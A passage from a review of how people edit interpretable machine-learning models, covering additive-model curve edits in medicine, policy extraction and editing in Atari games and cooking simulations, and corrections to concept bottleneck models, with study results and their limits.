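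A physician on the team used it on a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model had learned from 26,564 patients. Its curve for body temperature had a peak at 96°F, so a child at that temperature appeared to be in more danger than a colder one. The physician knew of no physiological reason for this and drew a line across the peak. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip after imagining a child with a temperature in that range dying because the model raised no alarm.

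The breathing rate curve needed a more careful edit. It fluctuated above the normal range, and a straight line would have removed the fluctuations but also a plateau at moderately high rates. Such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The physician kept the plateau by choosing the tool that makes a curve rise steadily with the smallest possible changes. Someone without medical knowledge would have had little reason to prefer one tool to the other.

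Some edits reflected values rather than facts. Very low blood pressure readings were rare and often measurement errors, and the model gave them a lower risk than moderately low readings. The physician raised that risk, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer sick children. Wang and colleagues note that they would make the opposite trade-off for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger.

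They also edited the pneumonia model. Its predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to the level of people 30 years younger, and they raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample. Two of them who had survived were now classed as likely deaths, and overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The panel of related features showed that the edit mainly affected women, who live longer. A mistake in an edit this narrow would hardly have changed overall accuracy.

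For both models, the feedback came from 5,000 patients in the training data. Editors could use it to catch a disastrous edit, but not to show that an edit improves predictions for new patients. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there.

They also tried the program with seven data scientists, using a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the data scientists thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score for low debt anyway. One wanted a steady relationship between debt and repayment and thought other features would account for inexperience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third was unwilling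 to change the score without asking a finance expert.

Earth scientists have adopted the same kind of editing. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) takes a model of how far ground slides sideways in an earthquake and, without retraining it, changes the learned curves for features whose physics is well understood. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) edits a model that finds overshooting tops, the domes that rise above severe thunderstorms, in satellite images. Its curve for brightness had an odd spike at dark values. The researchers first assumed that the model was using shadows as a clue, but they found this was wrong when they checked which parts of the images caused the spike. If they had edited the curve based on their first explanation, they would have recorded a plausible but false reason for the change.

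### Constraints from a survey of clinicians

Little direct evidence shows whether practising experts' edits improve predictions on new cases. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, but they retrained a model instead of editing one. They used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict ten-year survival. Clinicians expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, as the cancer's stage increases, if everything else is equal. Two standard models trained on the same data violated this expectation in different ways.

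Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about which features should have an effect in only one direction, then trained a model constrained to match their answers. It performed as well as the unconstrained one. The researchers' explanation is that many models can fit the same data equally well, and training picks one more or less arbitrarily. Clinicians can therefore rule out the implausible ones without reducing accuracy.

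This differs from the asthma case, where the pattern was real and removing it should lower accuracy on the available data, and from the email classifier, where the constraints did lower accuracy. The clinicians stated only the direction of an effect, which is probably easier to get right than the importance of a word, and the model had far more data to determine the rest.

Vallon and colleagues also showed clinicians how each model reached its prediction for individual patients and asked which model they preferred. The more the two models differed on a patient, the more easily the clinicians saw the difference. Experts may therefore struggle to tell which model is at fault when the two differ only slightly. McDermott's experts had an easier task because the mistakes in a faulty computer diagram are visible, unlike the error in a survival estimate of 74% that should be 76%.

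### Training on corrected explanations

A neural network has no separate curve for asthma to redraw. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a substitute in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person marks the inputs that should not matter, such as the background of a photograph. During training, the algorithm measures how much a small change in each marked input would alter the prediction, and adds the squares of these amounts to the error it is trying to reduce:

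total error = prediction error + λ × (sensitivity to marked inputs)²

λ sets the weight given to the correction. If λ is too small, the correction has no effect on the network, and if it is too large, the network may fit the correction but become less accurate.

The method penalises a network for using marked features but doesn't specify which features it should use instead. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with small coloured images in which either of two patterns revealed the correct answer. In one, all four corners had the same colour, and the other involved three pixels in the top row. They trained a network, marked the pixels it relied on most, and trained a second network with a penalty for using those pixels. The second network used the other pattern. A third, penalised for using either pattern, had low accuracy.

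Here the switch was useful because it showed that the data contained two solutions. In a hospital it could mislead. If a clinician marks asthma as irrelevant, a network can get much the same information from wheezing, chronic lung disease and other features. The explanation will no longer include asthma, so the clinician may believe the problem is gone. Marking the substitutes too works only while the clinician can recognise them, and each one may also contain information the model should use. The additive model has the same correlated features, but an editor can at least look at every curve.

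### Overrides of sales forecasts

Research on business forecasting has much more data, although it studies planners overriding single forecasts rather than editing the forecasting model. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average.

Results varied widely around the average. Big adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which more often went in the wrong direction, a sign of optimism about sales. Size probably mattered because planners made large changes when they had information the model lacked, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when a number merely looked wrong to them. In an earlier experiment, Goodwin found that people made fewer harmful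 adjustments when they had to give a reason, but still made the useful ones.

An edit to a model could repeat the same unjustified small change in every future case. But an editor can test an edit on many past cases before using it, which a planner facing a single forecast cannot do. The companies' results therefore suggest which model edits to distrust, but not how often model edits go wrong.

People also like being able to make changes, whether or not the changes help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people to predict students' test scores and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. About a third chose the algorithm when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. In another experiment, almost as many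 people chose the algorithm when the limit was two points as when it was ten. Those who could make changes also forecast better, largely because more of them used the algorithm.

Offering users a little control can therefore be worthwhile even if their corrections add nothing. Users' enthusiasm is also poor evidence that their edits are good. All seven data scientists gave GAM Changer the highest possible rating for enjoyment, but the study did not measure whether their edits improved the loan model's predictions of who would repay.

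## Editing policies as trees and programs, 2018 to 2026

A policy's actions affect which situations it encounters next. This makes it harder to turn a trained network into something readable, and to correct the result, than with a predictor such as the pneumonia model.

### From network to tree

The obvious way to turn a neural policy into a decision tree is to record the action the network chooses in each situation it encounters, then fit a tree to those records. The tree will not copy the network perfectly. In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, a tree that moves its paddle slightly too late soon ends up far out of position. The network was never in that position, so the records contain no example of how to recover, and the tree's next mistake is likely to be worse.

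DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm from 2011, deals with this by letting the imitator play. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted it for trees and called the result VIPER. It works as follows:

1. The network plays, and VIPER records the situations and the network's actions.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
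3. The tree plays, mistakes included, and VIPER records the situations it reaches.
4. The network supplies the action it would have taken in each of those situations, and VIPER adds these examples to the earlier ones.
5. The algorithm fits a new tree to everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats from step 3. At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

McDermott got his rules in much the same way, by showing configuration experts the faulty diagrams R1 had drawn. Unlike those experts, a network can label thousands of situations in seconds.

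VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is costly. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight of a situation s as:

weight = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) for any action a)

V(s) is the total reward the network is expected to earn from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action. Suppose V(s) is 10 points. If the ball is moving away, the expected total after the worst move might still be 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move loses a point and the weight is 1, so VIPER uses that state ten times as often when fitting the tree.

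According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, although still not the best possible for their size. However, Kohler and colleagues found that in the original Atari version of Pong, trees of the same size played about equally well with and without VIPER's weights.

Their own system, INTERPRETER, uses the same cycle but aims to produce a program people can read and edit. An ordinary tree tests one quantity at a time, so it needs many tests to approximate a simple comparison such as "the ball is higher than my paddle". INTERPRETER can also test the difference between two quantities, so it can write that comparison in one line. It ignores quantities that never change, limits the size of the tree, and turns the tree into Python if-else statements. This takes a few minutes. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat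 the networks in six of eight Atari games, but they played Tennis worse than the network and could not control two simulated walking and hopping robots.

The programs work from the positions of objects rather than the picture on the screen. Another program, OCAtari, reads these positions from the game's memory and supplies them under names such as "Ball.y", so somebody had to decide beforehand which objects to include. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a policy cannot respond to low oxygen, and an editor cannot write a rule about it, unless the oxygen level is one of the named quantities.

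A program that copies a policy perfectly can still be hard to edit. In a crop simulator, Kohler and colleagues extracted a program from a simple fertiliser schedule that a human expert had written for maize. The schedule applies 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after sowing, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. The program chose exactly the same amounts, but its tests subtract unrelated quantities from one another. One checks whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. A farmer who wanted to delay the second application by a week would have trouble working out which number to change. An agricultural researcher confirmed that the most influential quantities made sense, but nobody edited the program.

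### Training a tree or program directly

Some networks behave in ways that no small tree can imitate, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that trees distilled from them perform poorly. The alternative is to train the tree itself by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because training works by small adjustments, and a small change to the threshold of a yes-or-no test either leaves the answer the same or flips it.

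Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, start from a softer test:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w their weights, b the threshold and α the steepness of the change. The result, y, moves gradually from 0 to 1, so a small adjustment to w or b always changes y. When the policy acts, it rounds each test to a yes or no about a single input, but training adjusts the weights as if the test were gradual. The finished policy is an ordinary tree, except that each leaf holds probabilities for several actions.

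Small trees trained this way learned badly, so Paleja and colleagues began with 256 leaves and afterwards removed branches that the policy could never reach, such as one that requires the agent to be both holding and not holding an onion. Two trees for a cooking game shrank to two and three leaves. They were easy to read but performed much worse than neural networks in the same game.

A tree also cannot repeat an action until something happens, which a program can do with a loop. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, built LEAPS, which searches for whole programs. It first learns from 35,000 random programs to represent each program as a list of numbers, so that programs with similar behaviour have similar lists. For a new task, it tries a batch of programs, then draws the next batch from lists close to those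 of the most successful programs.

Trivedi and colleagues tested LEAPS on Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. For the task of climbing a staircase, LEAPS found a program with a loop that always succeeded, on both a 12 by 12 grid and a 100 by 100 grid. VIPER's trees scored 0.02 out of 1 on the small grid and 0 on the large one. The loop repeats the same moves for each stair, so the number of stairs does not matter. But LEAPS did worse than VIPER and a neural network on a task that required collecting a marker from every square, because the random programs it had learned from were rarely complex enough.

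### One-line edits in Seaquest and Pong

The manual for Seaquest tells the player to rescue as many divers as possible, but the game's reward comes from shooting enemies. The network that Kohler and colleagues trained therefore fought sharks rather than surfacing with the divers it had picked up, and the program they extracted from it did the same. They added one line at the top of the program that makes it go up if the first diver's horizontal position is above zero. This edit raised the share of cases in which the program brought at least one diver to the surface from 18.6% to 98.5%.

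Kohler and colleagues do not discuss how the edit affected the game score, which the network had learned to increase. The score may well have fallen, because while the new line's condition holds, it overrides everything below it and moves the submarine up without shooting. Most of the program's other actions combine movement with firing. The edit also aims to save only one diver, whereas the manual's goal is to save as many as possible. The edit produced the behaviour the editors wanted, but these results do not show whether the edited program is better for a player who cares about both divers and points.

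The fault in Pong was harder to see. SCoBots, an earlier system by Quentin Delfosse and colleagues, builds policies from named quantities, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle, and then extracts a list of rules. Delfosse and colleagues used it to discover that Pong agents often follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. During training the two are at nearly the same height (the correlation is 99.9%), so following either one works. When they changed the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball, many policies failed.

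INTERPRETER's Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests. Kohler and colleagues replaced "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y" and left the threshold unchanged. The edited program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer got worse when the opponent stood still. Delfosse and colleagues had made the same repair with SCoBots by hiding the opponent and retraining the network.

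In this case, the edit is known not to have lowered the score. But the repair was particularly easy because the two quantities were nearly identical in training, so the old threshold still worked for the new quantity. If a policy had relied on a quantity that tracked the intended one less closely, the editor would also have needed to find a new threshold. No number of test games against the normal opponent would have revealed the fault, so someone had to suspect it and build a version of the game in which the ball and the opponent moved separately.

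For Tennis, the researchers contributed knowledge about the structure of the task. They noticed that the game requires different play above and below the net, extracted a separate 32-node program for each side of the net, and wrote one line to choose between them. The combination outperformed single programs of 32 and 64 nodes.

### Why two edits can depend on each other

An edit to a policy changes not only what the policy does but also which situations it reaches, so the total effect of two edits is not necessarily the sum of their separate effects. With an email classifier, the effects do add up if the two edits affect different messages, because sorting one email differently does not change which emails arrive next.

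The performance-difference formula makes this precise:

J(new) − J(old) = expected sum of A(s, a) over the situations s the new policy reaches and the actions a it takes in them

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

J is the average total reward in an episode. V and Q are defined as in VIPER, but for the old policy. V(s) is the total reward from s onward if the old policy continues, and Q(s, a) is the total if the agent takes action a once and then returns to the old policy. The advantage, A(s, a), is the reward gained or lost by that single change of action. Bastani and colleagues use a version of this formula to relate a tree's mistakes to the reward it loses compared with the network.

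Suppose a delivery robot starts in place A. It can stop, which earns a reward of 1, or go to place B, which earns 0. In B, it can wait, which earns 0, or deliver a parcel, which earns 3. The old policy is to stop in A and wait in B.

Under this policy, V(A) is 1 and V(B) is 0. Going on to B has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1, because the old policy would only wait there. Delivering in B has an advantage of 3 − 0 = 3. The formula then gives the effect of each edit:

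| Edit | What the robot does | Sum of advantages | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stops in A | 0 | 1 |
| Go on from A | Goes to B and waits | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| Deliver in B | Stops in A and never reaches B | 0 | 1 |
| Both | Goes to B and delivers | −1 + 3 = 2 | 3 |

Together the two changes triple the reward, but the first does harm on its own and the second does nothing, so an editor who tries them one at a time may discard both.

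The irrigation policy could have the same problem. A grower might write one rule to hold back water when rain is forecast, and another to water heavily if that rain does not come and the soil becomes very dry. The first rule alone may damage the crop in some years. The second alone hardly ever applies, because the unedited policy does not let the soil get that dry. Together, they might save water at little risk.

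Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten possible edits can be combined in 1,024 ways. An expert can contribute more here than an automatic search, because a grower who knows why the two rules belong together will propose them together.

The formula also shows that test cases recorded from an old policy leave out situations that only the edited policy reaches. The robot's records, for example, would contain no visit to B. In ripple-down rules, by contrast, the stored reports stay the same whatever rule the expert adds. To find out what an edited policy does in the new situations, an editor has to run it from the start, in a simulator or in the world.

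### Accepting an edit only after a test

Ringer and Tokic use INTERPRETER's method to turn networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, then remove branches to make the trees readable. After each removal, their program reruns the policy and keeps the change only if it passes what they call a non-inferiority test. The program records each accepted change with its measured effect, so a person can trace how the tree reached its final form.

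Ringer and Tokic's most successful method requires a pruned tree to earn a minimum average reward, much as a non-inferiority trial in medicine tests whether a new treatment could be worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The minimum depends on two settings, the reward a single step may lose and the reward the policy may lose overall. Suppose the original tree earns 200 points, each step may lose 5% of that, and the total loss may not exceed 20%. The first pruned tree must then earn at least 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn at least 182, and the minimum can keep falling this way until it reaches 160.

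Ringer and Tokic's method chooses which branches to remove by counting how often the policy uses them. They acknowledge that some rarely used branches are crucial, so they also check the reward. But this check works only if the rare situation comes up during the test runs. A branch that saves a crop in a once-in-thirty-years drought would look useless in most samples of ten seasons.

Chance also makes it hard to tell whether an edit has lowered a tree's score. In one version of a spacecraft-landing game, the full tree averaged 236.5 points, a tree with 121 leaves averaged 136.8, and one with 32 leaves averaged 206.4. Each tree's results had a spread of roughly 90 to 165 points around the average. If that spread is the standard deviation between landings, an editor would need several hundred landings with each version to distinguish a ten-point loss from luck. A medical trial allows for this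 uncertainty when it applies its margin, unlike a simple minimum on the average.

A person could apply the same non-inferiority test to edits made by hand, such as the two edits to the delivery robot's policy. A rule that accepted only improvements would reject both. The non-inferiority test accepts "deliver in B", because it loses nothing, and then accepts "go on from A", which now gains 2. If the editor tries "go on from A" first, the test rejects it, and the editor has to try it again after adding "deliver in B". Ringer and Tokic's program retries removals that failed earlier, but if it pruned the tree between the two edits, it might delete the new instruction for B, which the robot would not yet have used.

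The test is also unreliable when the reward is flawed. The Seaquest edit was meant to correct a reward that ignored the divers. If the edit lowered the score by more than the margin, a test based on that score would have rejected the correction the editors wanted. They would have needed to count rescued divers as well as the score.

Ringer and Tokic's edits come from an algorithm, and they ran no user study. They measure readability by the number of leaves, but note that a larger tree with familiar terms may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

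### Three programmers and a live score

Trivedi and colleagues chose three Karel tasks on which LEAPS had found only mediocre programs, and asked three people with programming experience to improve the programs. None knew the tasks or Karel's programming language. They had 30 minutes for each program, including time to understand it. They first changed up to five statements, then started again from the original program and changed at most three. The screen showed the robot's movements, the original score, the current version's score and the best score so far.

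| Task | Original score | After up to 3 edits | After up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add markers to those in the bottom row | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Markers in the four corners | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. These percentages are high largely because the four-corner task started with a low score, which rose by 200% and 268%. The average score still rose substantially, from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and to 0.94 with five.

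The most successful edits to the four-corner program added a loop that goes forward nine squares, puts down a marker and turns right. The original already contained most of these actions but not the loop. It also contained a long run of pointless right turns, which the editors left in because deleting each one would have used an edit.

The result for three edits probably benefited from practice, because the participants had already worked on the same program with five edits. They also had unusually good feedback, since the score measured exactly what they were supposed to improve and appeared as soon as they ran a new version. Many editors of real policies will have neither advantage. Trivedi and colleagues also did not check whether LEAPS could have found the same improvements by searching longer. With three participants, the test shows that programmers can repair short programs under good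 conditions, but not how often they would succeed.

### Fifty people in a simulated kitchen

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game that researchers use to study how well people and trained agents work together. The players fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it. In one strategy, one player puts ingredients on a counter in the middle and the other picks them up. Paleja and colleagues report that when a person tried this with a publicly available agent, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the pair scored nothing. The two could cooperate only if the person adopted the agent's less efficient strategy.

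Paleja and colleagues wanted to know whether people could fix such problems by editing their partner's tree. The tree worked from 13 yes-or-no facts, such as what each player was holding, and its actions were whole tasks, such as getting an onion. They divided 50 people into five groups of ten:

| Group | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person views the tree and changes it |
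| Automatic retraining | Tree | The agent trains for five minutes on a model of the person's play, and the person views the result |
| Viewing | Unchanging tree | The person views the tree |
| Hidden tree | Same unchanging tree | The person sees nothing |
| Neural partner | Unchanging neural network | The person sees nothing |

Editors could add or remove tests, choose different facts and actions, and change the probabilities in the leaves. They could grow the tree to 16 leaves and had no time limit. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens, aiming to score as high as possible in the last round. In the first kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass things to each other. In the second, each could work alone, but a soup with both onions and tomatoes earned 50 points instead of 30, which rewarded cooperation.

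Editing did not measurably help in the kitchen with the barrier. No group improved significantly over the four rounds, and people with the neural partner scored significantly higher than every group with a tree. Several editors still beat the neural group's best score in the third or fourth round, so editing helped some people.

In the open kitchen, editors scored significantly higher in the last round than people who could only view the tree. Their scores also rose significantly from the first round to the last, as did the scores of the group with automatic retraining. The neural partner again had the highest scores, but its lead over the editing group was not statistically significant. People who could view the tree did not do measurably better in either kitchen than those with the same tree hidden from them, so seeing what was wrong with a partner apparently helped little without a way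 to change it.

The comparison with the neural partner is weak evidence about editing itself, because the network was better from the start. With the simulated partners used in training, it had scored 403 in the kitchen with the barrier and 295 in the open one, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. The editing group had three sessions to close this gap. Their starting trees had only two or three leaves, so much of their work was writing new rules, which is closer to building a small expert system than to correcting a skilled policy.

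Before the study, Paleja and colleagues wrote simple fixed rules for both players in the open kitchen. When the players shared ingredients, they scored 408 together, well above the typical scores in all five groups. This comparison favours the rules, since both players were programs and neither had to adapt to a person. It still shows that, in a game this simple, a few good rules about cooperation raised the score more than the training did.

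Editors' usability ratings for the interface varied widely, averaging 58 out of 100 with a standard deviation of almost 28. Some rated it above 75 and others below 35. Editors rated working with their partner about as highly as the neural group did, even though the editors scored lower.

People familiar with decision trees improved more in the open kitchen and scored higher in its last round. Experience with video games made no significant difference. TEIRESIAS had a similar problem, because its users had to understand how the program represented knowledge as well as know their own field. The evidence is weak, because general gaming experience is not the same as skill at this game, and most of the participants were engineering students aged 18 to 32. With ten people in each group, the study could also have missed moderate effects.

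### Who can read a policy

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare INTERPRETER's Pong program with policies from three other systems, including SCoBots. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 for how well they could follow, trust and correct it, and gave INTERPRETER the best ratings. They did not have to edit anything or, according to the instructions, read the policies carefully. The ratings therefore reflect how easy the program looks to specialists, which may differ from how easy it is for someone else to change correctly.

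A larger study, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), compared people's opinions of a policy's description with how well they could use it. The 231 participants, recruited online, watched short videos of a simulated car on a motorway and predicted what the car would do next, first without help and then with a description of its policy. Each person received the description as a tree, a program, ordinary text, or simplified text with indentation.

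People with the tree predicted significantly more actions correctly than those with either kind of text, but people with little computer science experience did better with the simplified text. Participants also rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and one called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

The results suggest that the form should depend on the user, although users' preferences alone would favor text for everyone and average performance alone would favor trees. A physician or farmer may well have more in common with the less experienced group. Editing is also harder than predicting an action, because an editor has to know what the policy will do, what it should do instead, and what the change will lead to.

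Tambwekar and colleagues also tried the reverse order, having a person write the policy first and reinforcement learning improve it. They collected 400 policies for a taxi and a motorway car, each as a tree with a description in the writer's own words, and trained a network to translate the descriptions into trees. The network reproduced the whole tree correctly in 87% of cases for the taxi and 81% for the car. Policies that started from such a tree could begin with a higher reward than randomly initialised trees and reach a higher maximum. However, this result is for the best of 15 to 25 human-written starting points, so it does not show that a typical person's policy would help. Training can also change the writer's rules wherever a different action earns more reward. Someone who wrote a rule for a reason the reward does not include, such as rescuing divers, would have to check whether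 the trained policy still contained it.

No practising physician, farmer or plant operator edited a policy in their own field in any of these studies. The editors were researchers, programmers and students, and they worked on games. The closest any study came to involving a domain expert was when an agricultural researcher reviewed the fertiliser program without changing it. These studies therefore do not show whether deep knowledge of a task can make up for inexperience with trees and code. They also do not test whether an expert would notice a faulty policy, since the people who repaired Seaquest and Pong already knew what was wrong.

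## Editing named concepts and internal features, 2020 to 2026

When Kohler and colleagues replaced "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y" in their Pong program, they changed the code that ran. An edit to a named concept or an internal feature is less direct, because a neural network still produces the behaviour and may not respond as the editor expects. Expert systems had no close counterpart to this failure, since the inference engine applied the rules exactly as written.

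### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two steps. One network estimates named concepts from the input, such as whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, and a second network computes the answer from those estimates alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one on 36,369 knee X-rays to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use for grading. Its typical error was 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so relying on named concepts did not reduce accuracy on this task.

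Suppose the second step were a simple sum of two concepts, each estimated between 0 and 1:

grade = 1.5 × bone spur + 1.5 × narrowed joint

For one patient, the first network produces 0.2 for a bone spur and 0.8 for a narrowed joint, which gives a grade of 1.5. A radiologist looks at the same X-ray, sees a clear spur and changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises the grade to 2.7. The radiologist needs to know what a spur looks like, but not how the network detects one or how much a spur affects the grade.

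This is an override, so the next patient with a similar spur will get the same low estimate. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a system that stores each correction in a memory and reuses it on new cases that resemble the old mistake. A measure of similarity inside the network determines where a correction applies, whereas in ripple-down rules the expert chooses the condition.

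In Koh and colleagues' test, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, not a radiologist, made the corrections by replacing the model's estimates with stored values, most of which came from one radiologist's earlier readings. The result therefore shows how much accurate corrections can help, but not how often people make them.

Later work tried to get more from each correction. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that, in a test on bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the program corrected the least certain concepts first. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that correcting one concept normally leaves related concepts unchanged, and adds a step that adjusts them using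 statistical relations between concepts. This saves work, but an adjustment based on typical cases could be wrong for an unusual one.

Even accurate corrections can introduce new mistakes. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program moderately raised the value of every concept labelled as present in an image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. The corrections fixed 41% of the wrong answers but made 2.7% of the right ones wrong, which is about 750 repairs and 220 new mistakes per 10,000 images.

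### Information hidden in a concept's value

Koh and colleagues found that correction can also increase a model's error. They trained one version of the knee model with far more weight on accurate grades than on accurate concepts. When they replaced its concept estimates with the true values, its error went up slightly.

The usual explanation for such failures is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose severely arthritic knees often show another sign that is not on the list of concepts. Because training rewards correct grades, the first network may learn to output 0.6 for a spur without that sign and 0.9 for a spur with it. A radiologist would read both numbers as "spur present", but the second network has learned to use the difference. If the radiologist confirms the spur in a mild case by changing 0.6 to 1, the model may wrongly grade the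 knee as severe, even though the correction is accurate.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed how much information can leak through concept estimates. They trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used it on images that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones from those two estimates alone. Because the true answer to both questions was always "no", the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. An estimate such as "3% likely to be a 4" depends on the digit's shape, which the second network could use to tell odd from even.

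Rounding each estimate to yes or no removes much of this information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of rounded concepts could still carry more of it than expected, even when the concepts were meaningless. Strict models also perform badly when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared models given only a quarter of the usual bird concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model identified 56% of the birds, while one designed to let extra information through identified 74%.

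*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) concludes that some leakage is necessary because nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. For example, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if the list leaves out scales. On this view, leakage is harmless as long as the model still improves when someone corrects its concepts. The paper proposes achieving this by training the model to give good answers when all its concepts have their true values.

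One objection comes from the same researcher's earlier work. The extra information comes from the input, so a noisy image makes it wrong, and it stays wrong even after a person corrects every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Their model, MixCEM, gives the extra information less weight when its concept estimates are uncertain, which they tend to be on unfamiliar images. On noisy animal photographs, corrections raised its accuracy well above that of earlier models that allow leakage, but not always to the level it reached on clean images. Like the warnings added to ripple-down rules, the method treats unfamiliarity as a sign that the system may be outside its range.

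The other objection is that people rarely correct everything. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers with 50 concepts each and tried correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. The models, trained for full correction, did better with all 50 concepts corrected than with none, as intended. But in 91% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. The delivery robot's two edits had the same problem.

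Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training:

penalty = max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The penalty is zero when a correction helps or makes no difference, and otherwise grows with the harm. The penalty lowered the share of correction orders with a harmful point from 91% to 51%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The remaining harm was small. At the worst point in an order, the average increase in loss was 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. These are averages over many images, so the loss on a single image of a bird or a patient could rise much more. A program made all the corrections, and every one was correct.

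### Corrections made by people

People make mistakes and are often unsure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 online workers to describe birds and say how likely each possible colour or shape was. When the researchers entered these probabilities as corrections, some fixed wrong answers and others made right answers wrong. Most concept-based models learn from concepts marked as present or absent, so a correction of "70% yellow" is unlike anything in their training. Training on uncertain labels helped, but only partly.

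The workers also tended to give probabilities that were too low for unlikely features and too high for likely ones. An older set of labels for the same birds recorded confidence only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the results depended heavily on the number the researchers substituted for "probably".

A model can also learn to pass a concept to a person when the person is more likely to be right, as in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025). For one photograph of a sparrow, the model passed on five of 112 concepts for a person to label, including some that grass partly hid. But when the simulated people made realistic mistakes about concepts, a model that could pass concepts to them did no better than one that could not.

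In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma or a harmless growth. A model offered its own diagnosis, which was right for seven of the ten photographs, along with 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" that participants could adjust with sliders.

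Seven participants made 93 adjustments, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments mostly left the concepts at least as accurate as before but did not generally make the diagnoses more accurate. Participants who used the sliders gave the right diagnosis 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With so few people and photographs, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants also seem to have made nearly half the adjustments to see how the model would respond, so those adjustments are poor evidence of how well experts correct mistakes.

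Furby and colleagues suggest that adjusting concepts also helps people judge how far to trust a model. On photographs where nobody moved a slider, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. Where they did move one, their diagnosis matched the model's original one 66% of the time. But participants probably moved the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

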